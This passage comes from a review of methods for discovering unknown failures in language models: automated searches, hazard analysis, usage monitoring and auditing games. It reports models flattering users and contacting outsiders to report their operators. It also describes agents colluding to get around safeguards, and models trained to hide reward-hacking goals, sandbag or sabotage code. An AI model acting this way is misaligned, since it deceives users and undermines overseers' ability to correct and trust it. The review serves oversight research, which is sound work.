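$\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of tests derived from $v$ that the target has failed, $N$ counts the tests the search has derived from each question, and $\beta$ controls how much the search favours questions with fewer tests. Suppose $N(u)$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.5. One child has led to 10 tests and 6 failures, so its priority is about 0.87. Another has led to 2 tests and 1 failure, so its priority is about 1.11. The search picks the second child despite its lower observed failure rate, because two tests are too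 few to rule out a higher true failure rate.

Huang and colleagues ran the search on 12 models, with 100 steps starting from each of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and truthfulness. The models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search concentrates on areas where it has already found errors. Each step cost less than 10 US cents on average, so 500 steps on one model cost under $50, which is cheap enough to repeat for every new version.

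Software then converts each question, together with a description of what went wrong, into a list of numbers and groups failures whose numbers are close. A language model describes each group after seeing typical failures, borderline ones, and similar questions that the target model got right. The correct answers help keep the description from becoming too broad, such as "bad at anything to do with time" for a model that fails to convert between two time zones but handles dates well.

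Five computer science students checked samples of the results. They found 93.6% of the questions answerable and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with the judge model's marking in every case. Their average ratings for the descriptions of the groups were between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5.

Even a few wrong reference answers can account for a sizable share of a strong model's apparent failures. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and the model failed 31% of the questions, up to about a fifth of its apparent failures could be mistakes in the test. For a weak model that failed 90% of the questions, the share would be at most about 7%.

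Restricting the search to checkable answers also limits what it can find. There is no reference answer for how to reply to a user who wants to quit a job after one bad meeting, so ProbeLLM in its current form couldn't have found GPT-4o's sycophancy. Huang and colleagues say the method could extend to open-ended questions with a suitable judge, but using one would bring back the disagreements they avoided by requiring checkable answers.

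### Concepts inside the model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses existing benchmarks, so it needs no new test items. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one concept, such as cooking times in recipes. No expert has to propose the entries, and a language model labels each one from the text that activates it most. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the study's main example, has about 65,500 entries.

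The team uses the dictionary to look for two things. A benchmark gap is a concept that a benchmark's items rarely or never activate, and a model gap is a concept on which the model scores very badly. The score for a concept $c$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the model's score on item $i$ and $s_{c,i}$ is how strongly the item activates the concept. Suppose a model passes two items and fails a third, and a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in them. The model's ordinary average is 67%, but its score for the concept is only 0.2, because the concept was strongest in the item it failed.

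Running the autoencoder adds only a few per cent to the computation for a model of this size. Randomly dropping a fifth of each benchmark's items barely changed the method's scores. Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models. Their main analysis used ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, maths, reasoning and bias.

In that analysis, 314 concepts were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many concerned an assistant discussing itself, for example by explaining its own limitations. In a separate analysis of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, the method flagged two historical topics as possibly missing, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Arab Spring. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that the benchmark had no questions on either. This is convincing evidence of an omission because anyone can search the benchmark to check.

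Model gaps are harder to confirm. Some of Llama's lowest-scoring concepts matched weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as trouble with time, palindromes and arithmetic. Others concerned politely rejecting requests and keeping professional boundaries, which the team connects with sycophancy. The team treats these matches as validation. However, none of the ten benchmarks mainly tests whether a model refuses inappropriate requests. A low score on that concept shows that Llama did badly on items where the concept was active, but it doesn't show that Llama fails to refuse. The team also warns that a concept may score badly just because it appears in hard questions.

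Bohacek and colleagues also report weaknesses that they say nobody had studied before, such as in reasoning that appeals to intuition. As evidence, they show two benchmark items on which this concept was active and Llama answered wrongly. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when they were chosen after the analysis. A better test would use new questions of equal difficulty, half of them requiring intuition, and predict which half the model would get wrong more often.

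The team did run a similar experiment for another concept, foreign languages and names. Qwen3-4B, another of the models, answered a logic puzzle ten times with two unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It was right 80% of the time without names and 30% of the time with them. The team calls this direct evidence of the gap. But if the names had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also used only one puzzle and didn't test names such as Emily and Jack, so the problem could be names in general rather than foreign ones. These weaknesses would be easy to fix, because a few hundred more runs of a small model take little compute.

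### New to a benchmark or new to experts?

Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM uncovers "previously unseen failure modes". They mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and from existing benchmarks, grouped them, and checked which groups contained failures from both. Only a small fraction of groups did, and many contained only failures from ProbeLLM. ProbeLLM also produced more groups on its own than the benchmarks did, for example 10 compared with 4 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 11 compared with 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This isn't just because it collected more failures, since the groups for DeepSeek-v3.2 contained about 108 failures from ProbeLLM and 121 from the benchmarks.

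These results show that the new questions differ from those in the five benchmarks, but the number of new failure modes depends on how the failures are grouped. Suppose a model makes the same subtraction error in a benchmark question about money and a new question about cooking. Software that groups failures by type of error would put the two together and find nothing new. Software that also considers the topic might separate them and count the cooking error as a new failure mode. ProbeLLM groups by both error type and topic, and its macro step looks for new topics, so some of its new groups may contain familiar errors in unfamiliar settings.

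Grouping failures in different ways can give very different results. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 hard benchmark tasks by subject, by which models failed them, and by mixtures of the two. The number of groups ranged from 8 to 25. Tasks from more than one benchmark appeared in 40% of the groups when the grouping used only subject, and in 86.7% when it relied mostly on which models failed. The same failure could therefore look unique to one benchmark or common to several, depending on the grouping method.

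Huang and colleagues tested how much their grouping of failures depended on its settings. For pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting, they calculated how often each pair stayed together under the others. The average was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the target model. They describe this as high, and it does suggest a stable core, but at the lower end, pairs were separated under almost half of the other settings on average. The exact number of new groups is therefore less certain than the general result that ProbeLLM finds failures beyond those the benchmarks cover.

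Even a stable group of failures that appears in no benchmark may not surprise an expert. One of ProbeLLM's groups for GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting, a detail of a technique for studying molecules with magnetic fields. A chemist who knew how language models work might well have expected errors there. These failures are at most of the second degree anyway, because a wrong answer fails the check against the reference. The students who checked the results judged their quality, and nobody asked specialists whether the failures were new to them.

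The same issue arises when Bohacek and colleagues compare their method with garak, a toolkit that tests language models for security weaknesses. Their method recovered all three weaknesses that garak had found in Llama, and reported more than 8,000 gaps outside garak's categories. Recovering the known weaknesses is mildly reassuring, but the 8,000 figure mostly reflects the difference in size between a dictionary of tens of thousands of concepts and the 11 garak categories that the team chose to compare. A count like this can't show how many of the gaps are real or how many would surprise anyone.

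Anthropic claims more modestly that Petri finds new instances of misalignment. These may all be of the first degree, but they can still be valuable. If a model already has a reputation for deceiving users, a transcript of it deceiving a hospital is more useful to the hospital than another general warning.

To show that a finding is new to experts, researchers need to ask experts who haven't seen it, as Betley and colleagues did for emergent misalignment. The builders of an automated search could run a similar survey on a sample of its findings. They could also ask experts before the search to list the failures they expect, then count the findings that aren't on the list. Either test would take each expert a few hours, which is little work compared with building the search.

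### Where expert knowledge comes back in

None of these methods needs a panel to approve its test items. But each relies on existing human knowledge elsewhere:

| Tool | Starting point | How it grades results | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Researchers' seed instructions | Judge models, on 36 default dimensions | Transcripts with interesting scores |
| Bloom | A researcher's description of one behaviour | Automatic scoring of that behaviour | Agreement with hand labels |
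| ProbeLLM | Benchmark questions the target got wrong | A judge model, using reference answers | Samples of questions, grades and groups |
| Bohacek and colleagues' method | Existing benchmarks and a concept dictionary | The benchmarks' own scoring rules | Selected concepts and example items |

Grading is probably the most serious bottleneck for failures of the third degree. The Petri pilot produced 7,770 conversations. At 10 minutes each, one person would need about 1,300 hours to read them, so people read mostly what the judges flag. If the judges flag only 5% of the conversations that contain some new harm, experts reading the flagged transcripts will find at most 5% of the cases, even if they recognise the harm every time. Having more experts read the flagged transcripts won't help, but having them read a random sample of unflagged ones might.

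A judge model's description of what happened may also be wrong. In one family of attacks on AI agents, Saban found a large gap between a judge model's verdicts and what the agents had actually done on the network. A search guided by that judge would have explored the wrong places. If a test environment can record real outcomes, such as deleted files or network connections, graders should use those records as well as the transcript.

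The dependence is especially easy to see in Bohacek and colleagues' method, because they publish the instructions they gave to the language model that sorted their results. The dictionary itself favours no particular harm, but it is far too large to read, so the team asked the model to pick out concepts critical to evaluating language models. They told it that such concepts usually involve safety topics like toxic language, harm and bias, performance in areas like maths and coding, or a model's awareness of its own limits. This list is sensible, but it covers what experts already consider important, so the model could easily leave out a concept connected with a harm that nobody has recognised. The team also publishes the full results in a searchable web application, so other people can look for what the sorting missed.

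The team acknowledges that the dictionary can contain only concepts that the model represents internally. If a model has no internal concept of a user becoming isolated, this method can't reveal that a benchmark fails to test for it.

### Looking for the unusual first

A search can depend less on experts' existing categories if it looks for unusual behaviour and leaves people to decide afterwards whether it is harmful. Anthropic's work on whistleblowing with Petri is a partial example. While running Petri on varied seed instructions, Anthropic saw several models try to report wrongdoing by the organisations they worked for, sometimes by contacting outsiders. Earlier audits had already found this behaviour, but it was striking, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a failure. Anthropic accepts that such reports could in principle prevent serious harm, but considers them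 generally inappropriate for current systems, which often misunderstand the limited information they have.

In further tests, researchers read transcripts from one model, identified four factors that might encourage it to report wrongdoing, and varied them in controlled experiments on several models. Models sometimes tried to report even explicitly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. This suggests that they were responding partly to details such as secret documents and a powerful company, rather than to any actual harm. These cases are easier to judge, because even someone who thinks an AI system should report a real poisoning can agree that reporting someone for dumping clean water is a mistake.

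A more systematic version would score every conversation by how unusual it is compared with a chosen standard. If a chatbot flatters everyone, flattery won't stand out among its own replies, but it would stand out beside its predecessor's replies to the same messages. This comparison might have made the problem with the GPT-4o update easier to see before launch, even without a test for sycophancy. It would miss any failure both versions shared, so a tester might also compare the replies with those of other developers' models or of people.

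The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 conversations contain a harmful behaviour nobody has described. A grader designed to detect known harms flags one of the 20. A measure of unusualness flags 10 of them, along with 2% of the other 9,980 conversations. Somebody then has to read about 210 transcripts to find the 10 harmful ones. At 15 minutes each, that takes more than 50 hours, much of it spent on jokes, odd formatting and harmless misunderstandings.

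One in 21 is below the 9% threshold calculated earlier for keeping a benchmark item, but a lower threshold makes sense here because reading a harmless transcript in private does much less damage than publishing a mistaken test. For a widely used chatbot, 10 warnings are well worth 50 hours of work. A small team might not have that much time, and even a large one could lose patience if the first hundred transcripts were harmless. The readers also need to recognise the harm, so this approach helps with failures of the third degree but not the fourth.

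Grouping similar transcripts would reduce the reading, because people could look at a few from each group. But the most unusual behaviour may be too rare to form a group. In the ProbeLLM results that Huang and colleagues report, the software classed between 32% and 51% of the failures, depending on the target, as noise because they fitted into no group. Many probably were noise, but a failure that had appeared only once would be classed the same way, so a tester looking for something new should also read a sample of these failures.

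## What do hazard analysis and real use add?

Petri, Bloom and ProbeLLM start from something a person has supplied, such as a seed instruction or a benchmark question. Hazard analysis can produce starting points that nobody had in mind, because the analyst derives them from a description of what the system controls. Once a system is in use, developers can also look at what happens to its users, which may reveal harms that no expert would see in a transcript.

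### Starting from the losses

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use a hazard analysis method called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and nobody could drive them off the ferries. The ferries and the devices both did what their designers intended, so testing either alone would have found nothing wrong.

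The analysis has four steps. First, stakeholders name the losses they want to avoid, and the analyst identifies the system states (hazards) that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram showing who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback they get. Third, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's four possibilities: not giving the command, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Fourth, the analyst writes scenarios that explain why each of these might happen.

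In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted these steps for an assistant that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The team identified this failure by reasoning from what people value. Users value privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information, and an email is one way the assistant could cause it.

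Asking the four questions about the "send email" command gives further scenarios:

| How the command could be unsafe | What could happen | Why it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't send an email | A colleague travels to a meeting that has moved | The mail server rejects the message and the assistant gets no warning |
| The assistant sends an email | Colleagues learn about a medical appointment | The assistant treats every event title as suitable for sharing |
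| The timing or order is wrong | Colleagues rearrange their day around a time the user then rejects | The assistant writes to them before the user has confirmed |
| The assistant stops too soon | Only three of five people learn the new time | The assistant reaches a limit on how many tools it can use |

Analysts can list these failures before anyone has seen them, and each suggests a test. For the first, a tester would set up a mail server that rejects messages, which few ordinary test items would include. STPA can therefore improve elicitation, the step at which benchmarks most often miss new failures of this kind.

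Doshi and colleagues also turned two of their requirements into formal rules and used a program to check every possible sequence of the assistant's actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found a leak of private data without the rules and found none with them. For that one hazard, this is stronger evidence than any number of successful test runs. But the program checked a simplified model of the assistant, and the result holds only if private information is labelled correctly. The check also doesn't cover hazards the team left out of the model.

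### The diagram and the list

The scenarios an analyst finds depend on what the diagram includes. In the earlier example of the assistant that deleted old messages, the diagram would show "delete message" as a command, so the analyst would soon ask what happens if the assistant deletes something the user wanted. But the analyst would probably not think of a nearly full mailbox as the cause unless the diagram also showed the storage limit.

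They also depend on which losses are listed. If analysts studying a companion chatbot list only loss of privacy and suicide, they would have no reason to consider whether the chatbot gradually isolates its users. Leveson and Thomas leave the choice of losses to stakeholders, who may be managers, regulators or customers, so the method still relies on people agreeing about what matters.

However, a list of losses is probably easier to complete than a list of failures. People knew that losing touch with friends was bad long before chatbots existed. If "users lose contact with friends" is on the list, an analyst can ask how each thing the chatbot does might contribute to it, even if nobody has imagined a chatbot having that effect. This could sometimes lead the analyst to a failure of the fourth degree, which experts reading the transcript would not recognise. But it would only be a hypothesis,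 and someone would have to follow users to test it.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson created the method, so independent tests are more informative. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods in a study of 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements, but it also took the longest, which contradicts the claim about cost. Experienced engineers might get different results. A comparison of methods also can't show how many hazards all of them missed.

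### A frontier company on paper

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent working inside a generic frontier AI company, reconstructed from public documents. In the paper's diagram, a safety team and a software engineer oversee the agent, which changes the company's code. The losses include losing human control of that code, and one hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities.

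The analysis found that the safety team's command to shut down a running agent could be unsafe if it came after the agent had already done damage. In one scenario, the team sees the need to act but the company's procedures take too long. In another, a warning gets stuck in a queue. A benchmark that tests only the model can't detect either delay, because both happen within the company.

The Hugging Face attack happened a month later. When staff found the message board, OpenAI decided not to stop the run. That decision resembles the late shutdown in the analysis, although the people at OpenAI saw the warning and misjudged it. The resemblance is only weak evidence that STPA can predict failures, since "the response came too late" would fit many accidents.

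The diagram also has only one coding agent and no channel between agents, so the analysts had no reason to ask what about 1,200 agents could do by exchanging messages. OpenAI had made a similar assumption. Carlucci and colleagues discarded another scenario, in which the agent leaked data through side effects of its work, because it seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed. In the July attack, the agents got around safeguards that OpenAI had expected to hold, though this doesn't show that the discarded scenario was realistic. To avoid relying on safeguards that might not hold, analysts could repeat the analysis with each safeguard assumed to fail.

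The team also used two related methods. With the first, they checked whether published safety frameworks specify who is responsible for what. The public documents named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, although the companies may have such a person. With the second, they looked for problems that develop when everyone is doing their job reasonably well. For example, a company might upgrade its coding agent overnight while its monitors are still adjusted to the old one. Or the agent might write so many of the company's tests that its own mistakes become the standard for judging later work. The second method assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it would be poorly suited to studying agents that disguise their commands.

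Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they found occur in practice, and that other analysts would plausibly have found different ones. Language models also suggested many of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. The results are best used as a list of situations to test.

### Watching how people use a system

Developers can also look for failures in real conversations, but reading millions of them would be impractical and would invade users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to solve both problems. A language model summarises each conversation without private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Another check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts can then browse the groups without deciding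 in advance what to look for.

Clio is cheap, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. It can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines, and banned them.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The team knew those categories in advance, so the result is evidence that Clio can recover known topics, but not that it would find an unknown failure. Grouping conversations by what the user asked for can also hide a failure. A conversation in which a chatbot tells a lonely user to avoid their friends may end up in the same group as one in which it gives good advice about loneliness. An analyst would have to group the conversations by the chatbot's behavior to separate them.

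Clio's privacy protections also make rare harms harder to find. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines these protections, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. If a harm occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million would contain about 10 cases, and under that minimum Clio would discard them even if it grouped them perfectly. A sample of 10 million would contain about 100 cases and, at the same price per conversation, cost about $4,900. A larger sample wouldn't help with a single user who had 60 harmful conversations over two months, because they all come from one account. The published results also exclude business customers and people who use the model through the developer interface, where many agents run.

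### Reports from users and outsiders

Users notice some failures, and their feedback helped OpenAI confirm GPT-4o's flattery within days. But users complain only if they realise something is wrong and bother to report it. Suppose an update harms 10,000 people. If 20% of them notice and 1% of those complain, the developer gets 20 complaints. If the harm is a slow loss of contact with friends and only 1% notice, the developer gets one complaint, which would be easy to dismiss.

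Incident databases collect reports of harm from many systems so that developers can learn from other companies' failures. Public databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they over-represent dramatic events. They also leave out incidents that companies do not disclose, which would include most of OpenAI's if the California complaint is right.

Outside researchers can search for flaws instead of waiting for an incident. In computer security, researchers typically report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI. It would have standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass each report to other developers whose systems may have the same flaw. Sharing reports between developers is especially useful because a failure that all models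 share leaves no pattern in their benchmark scores.

Some harms appear in neither logs nor complaints. If a chatbot helps someone write a convincing scam, the victim may never know that AI was involved, and the log contains only a polite email. A person who follows bad advice may suffer the consequences months later and blame something else. Logs also can't show what users would have done without the chatbot, such as calling a friend. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, the developer has no logs.

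### Measuring what people actually do

Researchers have to measure outcomes to find harms like these. Outcome studies can also show that a feared harm is smaller than experts expect. Leading language models do better than experts on written biology tests, so researchers and policymakers worry that the models could help novices make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help people with little laboratory experience do the practical work.

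Researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group had ordinary internet access, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone and without instructions as they tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, the core sequence of tasks for making a virus from its known genetic code.

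Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. There were only nine successes, so one or two more in either group would have changed the result noticeably. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

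Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people who got further in a task are counted again at each step. When the team pooled all the tasks, it estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the main result.

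The participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for measuring the outcome. During the study, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't settle what later models can do. The models tested often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a model that got these right might help much more. People with laboratory experience might benefit more or less than novices. The trial does show that a high score on an expert-level biology test was not enough to predict a large practical effect. The tests may well have measured the models' knowledge correctly, but succeeding in a laboratory also takes manual skill and the ability to ask the right questions.

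A randomised trial can also detect new failures without anyone knowing how the harm comes about. Researchers could give some volunteers access to a companion chatbot and compare their friendships with those of a control group a year later. If the chatbot was isolating people, the difference could show up even if every transcript looked fine to a clinician. But the researchers would have to measure friendships, and they couldn't ethically run the trial if they had strong reason to expect serious harm. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already available.

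### What European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Their developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). A Code of Practice sets out how developers can do this and lists four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

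Developers who sign the Code also agree to look for systemic risks beyond those four, using information such as past incidents and monitoring after release. Their evaluations must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A perfect score on benchmarks for the four named risks would therefore not meet the Code's requirements alone.

However, the duty covers only severe risks on a European scale, so a new failure that harmed a few hundred people might fall outside it. The Code also gives developers a lot of freedom in how they search. A developer could use STPA, an automated search or a brief brainstorming session, and these would differ greatly in what they found. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the Code for not explaining how to turn its requirements into a working system. Other standards offer little help because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*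 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out, most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose systems.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well common benchmarks cover the risks the Code does describe. A language model sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 22 categories of capabilities and tendencies. On a sample, its classifications agreed well with those of experts, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.82. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up. No question tested for evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research or collusion between AI systems. The agents in the Hugging Face attack a year later did something close to colluding, which the regulators had listed as a risk but the benchmarks didn't test.

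The zeros partly reflect which benchmarks the team chose. It mostly picked ones that large developers commonly report, and 59% of the questions came from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. It left out HarmBench and a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using. The 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation is also misleading. A history question could count towards it, because the team treated a wrong answer as a sign of making things up, and making things up as a component of manipulation. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also run confidential tests, and present their own results as a description of the public evidence.

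*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks covering all four named risks, including loss of control. Public benchmarks therefore no longer leave three of the four almost entirely uncovered, though Emmerson and colleagues describe coverage as still uneven. The two studies are not a clean comparison of 2025 with 2026, because the later one selected benchmarks for their relevance to these risks. It also didn't use the same 22 categories, so its results don't show whether each of the earlier gaps has closed.

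They tested 18 models on reworded items and on versions set in simulated workplaces. Counting only a model's worst response to each item lowered its score by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model with a random 90% chance of passing each of five versions would pass all five only 59% of the time, a drop of 31 points. Either way, some users would receive bad responses that the average score doesn't show.

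The team also asked 21 people to try the public dashboard that displays these scores. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

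## Can a search for unknown failures itself be tested?

The European Code asks developers to look for unexpected behaviour. As calculated earlier, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it had a good chance of detecting a failure. Nobody can measure that chance directly for a failure that hasn't been described yet, but researchers can hide known failures and count how many a search finds. They can also check whether old tests detect failures discovered later, or use the failures found so far to estimate how many remain.

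### Hiding a flaw from the testers

In an auditing game, a red team trains a flaw into a language model, and a blue team that doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. Because the red team knows the flaw, a referee can check whether the blue team found it.

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective, so skilled people can find a flaw nobody has told them about. But with only four attempts on one model, the true success rate could be from about 20% to 99%. The game also included no models without a hidden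 objective, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported a flaw that wasn't there. And each team could play only once, because afterwards it knew the answer.

Language-model agents can repeat the game as often as researchers like, since each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activations with interpretability tools. The agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but combining their findings is difficult because a developer who didn't know the answer would have to pick it out of ten reports.

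Anthropic used this game both to develop and to test the agent, so the rates may be too high. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning, which suggests that outside testers who can only chat with a model would do worse.

The company tested two other agents. One searched for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. The other built tests for behaviours that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The three tasks used different models and flaws, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but they fit the earlier distinction between measuring a behaviour that somebody has already named and discovering a new one.

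### Fourteen behaviours, planted four ways

AuditBench is a much larger trial. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, producing 56 models. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the team trained two models on example conversations and two on invented documents that described it. The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to, using a weaker method on half of them and a stronger one on the rest.

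The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of work on a target model, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

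The way the team planted the flaw affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. On the conversation-trained models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

This makes it hard to say how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. By the earlier formula, a clean result lowers that chance to about 12% if the detection rate is 86.6%, the best tool's rate on the easiest group, but only to about 44% if the rate is 22.2%. A developer can't tell which figure applies without knowing which planted models a naturally flawed one would resemble.

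AuditBench also distinguishes eliciting evidence of a flaw from recognizing it, because some agents had the evidence and still missed the flaw. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its Petri transcripts described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Extra evidence could even make the search worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and had a lower overall success rate (30.9%).

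The scoring is generous, since a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but a developer who investigated all ten guesses would spend most of their time on false leads.

### False alarms

A game can measure false alarms only if the red team includes sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game. The red team supplied three sound models and two that deliberately did worse on a test than they could. It gave some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

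The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it caught the model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging every model. Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and so few models can't give reliable rates. Their red team was also trying to fool the testers, which doesn't happen when a failure arises by accident in training. But ordinary models also have plenty of harmless oddities, so false alarms are likely to be a problem in real audits.

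Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in a game at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two sound ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly; coin tosses would get all five right 1 time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the sound models.

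This task was easier than the other game because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Even so, the agent's report and average scores exposed only one of them. The agent had correctly flagged sabotage in almost all the relevant transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit still needs a person.

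In a later exercise, described in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's audit failed to detect a model that staff had trained to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The model resembles chatbot B in the earlier example, which isolates users only after several weeks. Staff hadn't trained the model to avoid mentioning its behaviour, so the main difficulty was probably getting it to show the behaviour during the audit. Anthropic says the result is consistent with its view that its audits may miss behaviour that occurs rarely, or not at all, in its tests and internal use.

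| Trial | Who searched | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams of people | 3 of 4 teams found the one flaw | Not tested |
| Anthropic, 2025 | An agent for open-ended search, with people reading its transcripts | 7 of 10 | Many transcripts to review |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An agent, with chat alone or the best tool | 35.5% or 58.0% of runs | Ten guesses allowed per run |
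| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One team of people | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 sound models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 sound models |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company's usual audit methods | 0 of 1 | Not reported |

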